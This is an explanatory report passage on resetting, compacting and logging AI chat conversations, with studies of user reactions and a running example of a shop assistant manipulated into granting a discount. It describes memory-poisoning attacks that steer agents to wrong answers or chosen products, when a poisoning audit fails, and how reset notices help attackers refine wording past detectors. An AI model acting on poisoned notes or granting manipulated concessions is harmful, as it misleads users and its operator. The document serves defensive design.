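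OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention evaluate each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives a similar reason for keeping text for 30 days. Within a single chat, a check on one request can still detect a slow escalation if the developer sends the whole history, as programs normally do, but truncation removes the earlier messages that the check needs.

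The conversation-level detectors described earlier therefore need the stored transcript. If the operator can't keep it, the harness could keep each turn's rating instead. The ten ratings in the example would be enough to raise the alarm, but investigators couldn't tell from them why the ratings rose.

### Tracing a poisoned memory

When an agent's saved notes are the source of the problem, an investigator has to find which of them caused the harm. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, present a method for this. It needs the complete memory store, a list of harmful events, and a way to run the agent again. Each event consists of the request, the harmful output and the notes that the agent retrieved. The method then works as follows:

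1. It removes one of the retrieved notes and runs the request again.
2. It measures how much the harm falls. This influence score is h(y) − h(y₋ₘ), where y is the original output, y₋ₘ is the output without note m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise.
3. It gives each note an anomaly score, which is higher the more the note contradicts others on similar topics.
4. It scales both scores, adds them with weights of 0.6 for influence and 0.4 for anomaly, and removes the notes with the highest totals.

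The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model. In one test, poisoned notes made the model give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In the other, they steered a shopping agent to a particular product. Before the audit, the attacks succeeded 50 to 70 percent of the time on the questions and 80 to 83 percent in the shop. Afterwards, they succeeded 10 percent of the time on the questions with DeepSeek and never in the other cases. Removing the same number of notes at random barely helped, and when the audit used only one of its two scores, the attacks still succeeded 28 to 50 percent of the time.

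These results depend heavily on the weight. Of the four values tested, 0.6 worked best for every model and task. With weights of 0.4 or 0.8, the attacks still succeeded 19 to 40 percent of the time. An investigator who doesn't already know which notes are poisoned would have trouble finding the best weight by trial and error.

The method also fails when too much of the memory is poisoned. The table gives the attack's success rate on the questions asked after the audit.

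| Share of notes that were poisoned | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The 0 percent for DeepSeek at 20 percent poisoning conflicts with the 10 percent that Tan and colleagues report for the same setting in their main results. With either figure, attack success rises sharply between 20 and 25 percent poisoning. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned notes start to support one another. If two retrieved notes can each cause the harmful output, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so each has an influence of 1 − 1 = 0. The notes also look less unusual because they agree with each other. Yang and colleagues found that memory systems save new copies of planted text when an agent acts on it, so starting the audit late could make it harder.

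If the system hasn't logged which notes it retrieved, the auditor has to run the retrieval again, as Tan and colleagues did in the shopping test. This may return different notes if the memory has changed since the event. An operator who clears the memory right after an incident removes the material the audit needs, so it is better to copy the memory first.

An investigator could run the same kind of test on the shop conversation by removing one turn at a time from the transcript and checking whether the assistant still grants the discount. This isn't possible with only a summary of those turns, whether encrypted or readable.

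### When the law requires logs

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organizations that use these systems, according to the appliedAI Institute.

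None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, amended the timetable in the Act's *Article 113*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. For AI built into regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

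A chat about a coffee grinder would normally fall outside these rules. Article 12 refers to relevant events and doesn't expressly require the full text of conversations, so a high-risk system might comply without a transcript. A compaction that drops a safety rule could reasonably count as a relevant event. Companies that must keep logs can't rely on a model provider that deletes its logs after 30 days, because the legal minimum is about six months.

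A court can also order a company to stop deleting chats. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

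### Privacy and evidence

The court order shows why deletion can be worthwhile, since text that a company keeps for one purpose can later be used for another. Conversations may contain health records, financial details or business plans, and anything stored can leak. OpenAI reports that many organizations can't let a provider keep such material, because of their own security duties or promises to the people they serve. The grinder customer gave the shop her address, and someone in a crisis may tell a chat model far more.

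Deleting a conversation also removes evidence that can protect users. If a shop accuses a customer of tricking its AI assistant, the transcript may be her only proof that the assistant agreed to the price. A person harmed by a model's advice needs a record of exactly what it said, and so does a developer who wants to fix the fault.

Both providers are introducing systems meant to meet both needs. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September 2026. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due in phases from fall 2026, will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage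 they control. Until then, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5.2 with zero data retention in their internal applications.

These systems limit what the provider's staff can read, but the shop would still hold the customer's whole conversation. To protect the customer from the shop as well, the shop has to limit what it stores. It could delete ordinary chats after a month or two and keep the full text for longer only when someone has cut a conversation on suspicion. It would lose the records of some manipulations that come to light late, but it wouldn't need a permanent archive of every customer's messages.

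### A minimal log entry

Each time a harness or a member of staff cuts, rewinds or summarizes a conversation, the harness should write a short log entry. OpenAI's safety alerts are a useful starting point, since they record the time, the request and response IDs, the model, the type of concern and whether OpenAI registered a block. They don't contain the conversation, so an operator has to add the text. For the shop, an entry might look like this:

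| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Discount check failed: 30 percent granted, limit 10 percent |
| Time | December 3, 2026, 14:05 UTC, after turn 10 |
| Text before | Link to the stored transcript, turns 1–10 |
| Text after | Link to the stored summary, followed by turns 9–10 |
| Compactor version | Model name, full prompt and settings |
| Notice given | None |

With links, the shop can delete the text on its own schedule and keep the entry as a record that the intervention took place. The entry could also include a code computed from each text with a secret key, like the codes that authenticate user messages in Fei and colleagues' gate. If the customer later produced a copy from her phone, the shop could check it against the code. With encrypted compaction, the shop should store the encrypted item together with the readable turns it replaced.

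The compactor version has to include the prompt, because the same model can keep or drop a rule depending on how it is prompted. If the history was truncated instead, the field would contain the truncation rule or, for rewinding, the chosen turn. The harness should write the entry somewhere the agent can't edit.

The notice field should contain the exact words shown to the customer. If she later complains that the assistant broke its promise, the shop can check whether anyone had told her about the cut.

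## How users take silent and announced resets

If the notice field in the shop's log is "None", the customer isn't told about the reset and has to discover it herself. Suppose the shop resets her chat after turn 10. Her screen still shows all ten turns, including the assistant's assurance that the loyalty price applies, but the assistant's context is empty. When she asks for a second grinder at the same price, the assistant asks which grinder she means.

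She might blame a technical fault or a forgetful assistant. She might suspect that the shop is punishing her for haggling, or that a different model is now answering. She could guess the real reason only if she knew that the text on her screen can differ from the text the model receives.

She may also notice nothing. If she then writes "order another one of the $80 grinders", the assistant will be working without her instruction to wait until she has confirmed her address. She can see that instruction on her screen, so she has good reason to think it still applies.

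### How people explain lost context

Many users expect a model to remember more than it does. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes one user who told a model that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics. The model replied as if it remembered and offered to continue "our conversation". Another user asked whether the model remembered their last conversation, learned that it didn't, and moved on to a new task. After a silent reset, a model that replies as if it remembers could hide the cut for several more turns.

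Users who do notice a gap left by a deliberate reset would probably assume that the model had just forgotten. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), 10 of 16 participants named loss of context as the main way conversations with chat models go wrong, and one said that the model forgets the original goal of the conversation. Some re-explained everything or opened a new chat, and inexperienced users often gave up.

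A user can also suspect they are being punished. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who set off a red warning, expected a ban and typed a dramatic farewell. Nothing happened, and the user later laughed about it. This is one user's comment about a visible warning, so it shows only how readily someone can mistake a safety measure for a penalty.

Users who suspect that the model has changed are sometimes right. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers scored how far xAI's Grok 4 endorsed an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. On Grok's website in October 2025, the scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average through the API stayed at 24.8.

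No published study seems to have measured how people react when an operator silently resets their conversation. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) notes more broadly that research treats lost context as an engineering problem and leaves out what people do about it in the meantime. The evidence below is therefore indirect and comes from people who knew that a chatbot would forget, chose the cuts themselves, or lost a familiar model.

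### When people know the chatbot will forget

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), 127 people in the United States talked to a scripted chatbot twice, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to 63 of them as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and to the other 64 as a companion that would. The companion group saw their second chat below the first. One chat was about hobbies and tastes and the other about loneliness and relationships, in random order. Participants rated each chat from 1 to 7.

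| Average rating | "Stranger" | "Companion" |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, when loneliness came first | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Comfort, when loneliness came second | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Enjoyment, when loneliness came second | 4.77 | 5.70 |
| Wish to continue after a first chat about hobbies | 4.43 | 5.48 |
| Wish to continue after a second chat about loneliness | 4.27 | 5.24 |

All the differences except the one in the second row were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.016 and 0.036. This is modest evidence, because the study measured six outcomes and made several comparisons of each. Averaged over both chats, the two groups didn't differ significantly in comfort, enjoyment or wish to continue.

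The results suggest that people can welcome forgetting if they know about it before they say anything personal. Once they had started with an easy chat, they preferred the chatbot that remembered them. The grinder customer is closer to the second case, because she has already spent ten turns with the assistant. She also never agreed that it would forget the conversation.

Cox and colleagues also kept the "stranger" group's messages, to fix faults and count words, although they didn't read the content. Similarly, a shop that resets a chat and stores the transcript can truthfully say that the assistant no longer has access to the messages, but it shouldn't suggest that they have been deleted.

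People also disagree about what a chatbot should forget. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness a tool for building their own chatbots, which they used for seven to ten days. Participants noticed that the chatbots didn't always remember earlier conversations. In interviews and a design exercise afterwards, six wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that it wouldn't come up again. Six others wanted to keep everything, and one of them argued that real relationships include bad times too.

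One participant in the first group suggested blocking memories in a way the user could later undo. That would suit both groups, but a manipulative user could also undo the block. A shop could instead let its staff restore the text on request, after reading it.

### When users choose what goes

Users seem to like cuts to a conversation when they control them. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) built a chat program with an "Edit History" mode. A user can ask it to change a mistaken year or remove a digression, and a model then rewrites the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. Seventeen people, 15 of them technology professionals, did three tasks with this program and with an ordinary chat.

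The 17 participants preferred the editable version on all five measures, which included how clear the current assumptions were and how likely they would be to start over. All p-values were below 0.001, but they were calculated as if each person's three tasks were separate cases, 51 in total, which probably overstated the certainty. In three example conversations, editing cut the average length from 581 to 238 tokens.

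Several of these users wanted to see what had changed or go back to an earlier version, even though they had requested the edits themselves. A customer who didn't ask for the cut would have more reason to want her text back. An editable history would let a manipulative user remove the assistant's refusal. Barry and Hines acknowledge that such a history could create security risks and make it harder to establish who wrote what.

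Users find it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten something. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it. Some had deleted the information or asked the assistant to forget it, but still weren't sure it was gone. The researchers derived 15 categories from these accounts, such as health, money and emotionally vulnerable moments.

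They then built a program called FENCE, which keeps conversations in the categories a user has selected out of the assistant's saved memory. A banner names the categories it detected and the result. Fifteen people tried the same task with FENCE and with ordinary memory settings:

| Median rating | Ordinary settings | FENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system remembers | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Trust in how it manages memory | 3.0 | 4.0 |
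| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. With the ordinary settings, only three people found the page for managing memories, and seven asked the assistant to forget. The comparison doesn't isolate the banner's effect, because FENCE also changed what the assistant stored and let people choose the rules beforehand.

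Some participants agreed with a warning but not with its consequences. One objected to excluding a whole chat, with months of unrelated material, because of one sensitive passage. The same participant pointed out that a novelist might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, even though the program would correctly classify it as sensitive. An operator who resets a long chat because of one suspicious message can expect the same complaint.

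### What visible warnings change

Studies of warnings are also relevant, because a safety notice interrupts a conversation with a judgment about it. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second model to check each chatbot reply for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence or flattery. For the first week, 45 frequent chatbot users saw no warnings. In the second week, the extension displayed a small label under each reply, which users could click for an explanation.

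The extension flagged 43.9 percent of replies in the second week, but 33 of the 45 users found the frequency about right, and 37 found the warning they remembered best at most slightly disruptive. Users rated 435 of 647 visible warnings (67 percent) as helpful, and 44 of the 45 said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms.

Participants' trust in chatbots hardly changed, going from 3.27 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. They questioned or checked 8.7 percent of the flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8 percent when they were visible, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The study had no separate control group, and participants could earn up to $40 extra for giving feedback, so the favourable ratings should be treated with some caution.

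Most of these warnings criticized the chatbot, but a notice about manipulation could seem to criticize the user. One category covered users who try to override a chatbot's safeguards, but the researchers report no ratings for it. The most similar category with ratings covered chatbots that help users get around restrictions. Users rated one of five such warnings helpful, but five ratings are far too few for a conclusion.

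Some participants trusted replies more when the extension hadn't flagged them. A shop that announces only some of its cuts to a conversation could cause a similar mistake, because a customer who has seen one notice might assume that the assistant still has all of it whenever no notice appears.

### When the company decides: ChatGPT and Replika

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On September 27, after many users had begun protesting changes to the older model GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives this account. OpenAI had made the practice public, but users can't tell from a general announcement when their own chats have changed models.

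Reddit comments in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) show how this kind of change can look to users. One user complained that ChatGPT ignored their choice of model and then lectured them. Another said that new safety updates were blocking conversations they had had safely for months. ChatGPT's default model also received OpenAI's update for people in distress on October 3, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A user who noticed a different tone that month might have been talking to another model or to a new version of the usual one.

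Wu analyzed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written from August 2025 to March 2026 by people who mostly wanted OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. A language model sorted 57,419 of the posts by theme, leaving out those that were too unclear. The most common theme, at 15.3 percent, was how OpenAI was handling the dispute and whether users could trust the company. Another 7.9 percent were about changes to the model's behaviour through switching, safety measures and other settings. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 29.3 percent mentioned users' rights.

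These figures can't show how much of the anger was about switching. The protest began in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and peaked when it retired the model in February 2026. The 6,270 accounts also belonged to people who cared enough to use the hashtag, on average about ten times each.

The protest over GPT-4o's removal is better evidence of what users stand to lose. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users said they had spent time learning the model's quirks and building work routines around it, and felt that its removal had made this effort worthless. For some, being able to choose the model was a matter of principle, however good the replacement was.

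A case closer to a reset occurred on Replika, an app in which users keep up a relationship with one chatbot character. In December 2020, an update wiped the history users had built up with their companions. Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied 14,081 posts and comments from 2017 to 2020, selected by keyword from the app's Reddit forum. The number of posts tripled in the weeks after the update, and the researchers describe the reaction as grief.

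Their numerical evidence for grief is weak. Average sentiment fell but stayed slightly positive, at +0.102 on a scale from −1 to +1, and was above the +0.067 average for posts about lost progress over the whole period. The scoring program rates individual words, so a post saying "I love him and he's gone" can score as positive. Some of the extra posts were also about an ordinary fault, with users complaining that they couldn't reconnect to their companions after the update. The description of grief therefore depends on the researchers' own reading of the posts, which they leave unquoted to protect users' anonymity.

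Still, some people plausibly felt a real loss. Wu cites research on the shutdown of another companion app, Soulmate AI, which users described as anything from a technical deletion to a death. Few people will feel that way about a shop's assistant, but on a companion app, a silent reset could cause much more distress than the message that triggered it.

### A switch that the user can see

Anthropic does something similar to OpenAI's switching but announces it in the chat. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how this works for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1:

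1. Automated checks look for certain kinds of request, such as building malware or work on dangerous biology.
2. If a check blocks a request, an Opus model, which is less capable, answers it in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back.

Automatic switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps. If a user turns it off, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Switching back to Fable may not help while the original request is still in the conversation.

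Anthropic acknowledges that the checks block some harmless requests and asks users to report mistakes. The checks also cover saved memory, search results and files, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. In the shop, a sentence planted on the supplier's web page could likewise trigger a reset for a customer who had done nothing wrong.

The notice also gives an attacker information, and Anthropic publishes the broad categories that it blocks. It relies partly on charges to discourage repeated attempts. In some categories, including biology, it charges for requests that it blocks before any reply, to "disrupt coordinated attacks". These categories have the fewest false alarms, but an innocent user can still be charged for a request blocked by mistake.

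This design leaves the whole conversation in place, so it is easier to explain than a reset. Anthropic gives no figures on how users react to the notice.

### The argument over silence

The main argument for silent resets is that notices help attackers. An attacker learns from each notice that the last message, or something shortly before it, set off the detector. If they can start new chats, they can use this information to find wording that passes. Without a notice, the attacker may spend several more turns on an assistant that no longer has the messages that set up the attack.

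Resetting a chat silently could also avoid accusing innocent users. Suppose that 1 chat in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector flags 90 percent of manipulative chats and 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 chats, it would flag 90 manipulative and 4,995 harmless ones. More than 98 percent of the notices would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and nearly all of them would feel insulted if the notice mentioned manipulation.

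But those 4,995 people would also lose their conversations, and this is the main argument for telling them. A customer who knows about the cut can report a false alarm, repeat her instructions and save what she needs from the screen. If the shop says nothing, it also misses the complaints that would show how often its detector is wrong.

The argument about attackers is weaker for a full reset, because a full reset is hard to hide. Anyone can ask the assistant what it said earlier. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study did this, or proposed it, to check whether an assistant had forgotten something. A manipulative customer watches the assistant's answers closely and would probably notice soon, while an honest one might not notice until an order went to the wrong address. It is easier to hide the removal of a few turns or a switch of models, since the assistant can still answer most questions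 about the conversation.

There is little evidence on whether announced resets make users feel ashamed. The only example is the user who feared a ban after a red warning, and none of the studies measured embarrassment. The risk depends on the wording, because a notice can announce a cut without giving a reason that reflects badly on the user.

The evidence on trust weakly favours disclosure. Trust was higher with FENCE, which made its decisions visible, but hardly changed when Elangovan and colleagues displayed frequent warnings. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which people rated a chatbot with memory higher when they could see what it remembered. None of these studies compared people who learned of a cut from the operator with people who discovered it themselves.

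After a silent reset, the customer can lose work because she is relying on an instruction that the assistant no longer has. Unless the harness has pinned that instruction, the shop has removed a risk to itself by creating a new one for her. For an ordinary product, that is reason enough to announce every reset, regardless of how users feel about resets. Silence is easier to defend for a partial cut that removes none of the user's instructions, in a chat about something seriously dangerous.

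### Announcing the cut without the trigger

A notice can cover three things: that a cut took place, what the assistant can no longer see, and why the cut was made. The customer needs the first two to protect her work, but an attacker benefits most from the third. The example notices below are invented, and no study seems to have compared notices like these.

| Wording | Useful to an honest user | Useful to an attacker |
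|---|---|---|
| "We reset this chat because you tried to manipulate the assistant." | Explains the reset, but accuses her | Confirms what the detector found |
| "Something went wrong. Please try again." | Hides the cut and misstates the cause | Little |
| "A safety check has shortened this chat." | Gives a general reason, but not what is missing | Confirms that a detector fired |
| "The assistant can no longer see the messages above this line." | Shows exactly what is missing | Shows where the cut is, but not why |

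The last wording gives the customer most of what she needs. After a rewind, though, she could still work out where the shop thought the trouble began if the line's position showed that the assistant could see turns 1 to 3 but not turns 4 to 10. A full reset avoids this, because the line always comes after the latest message, but it also removes more harmless text.

The shop can reveal less about why it made a cut by using the same notice every time, whether it was saving space, repairing a fault or removing manipulation. This works best in long chats. A ten-turn chat is far too short to need compaction, so an attentive user could still guess that the cut wasn't made to save space. Microsoft's turn limit for Bing avoided this problem because it applied to everyone, so reaching it revealed nothing about any particular user.

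Naming a broad category is a compromise. Naming categories helped people understand FENCE, but those people had chosen the categories themselves and had no reason to evade them. A category makes the most sense when the user needs it to correct a mistake, as a biology student might after Anthropic's checks block a homework question. The grinder customer doesn't need one, because staff can look into her complaint whatever the reason for the reset.

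The shop's notice could therefore read: "The assistant can no longer see the messages above this line. Please repeat any instructions you still want it to follow. Our staff can confirm prices and look up anything you need from the earlier chat." The second sentence prompts the customer to repeat her instruction about the address. The third directs her to staff, who can check the loyalty price in the stored transcript, and gives her a way to object if the detector was wrong.
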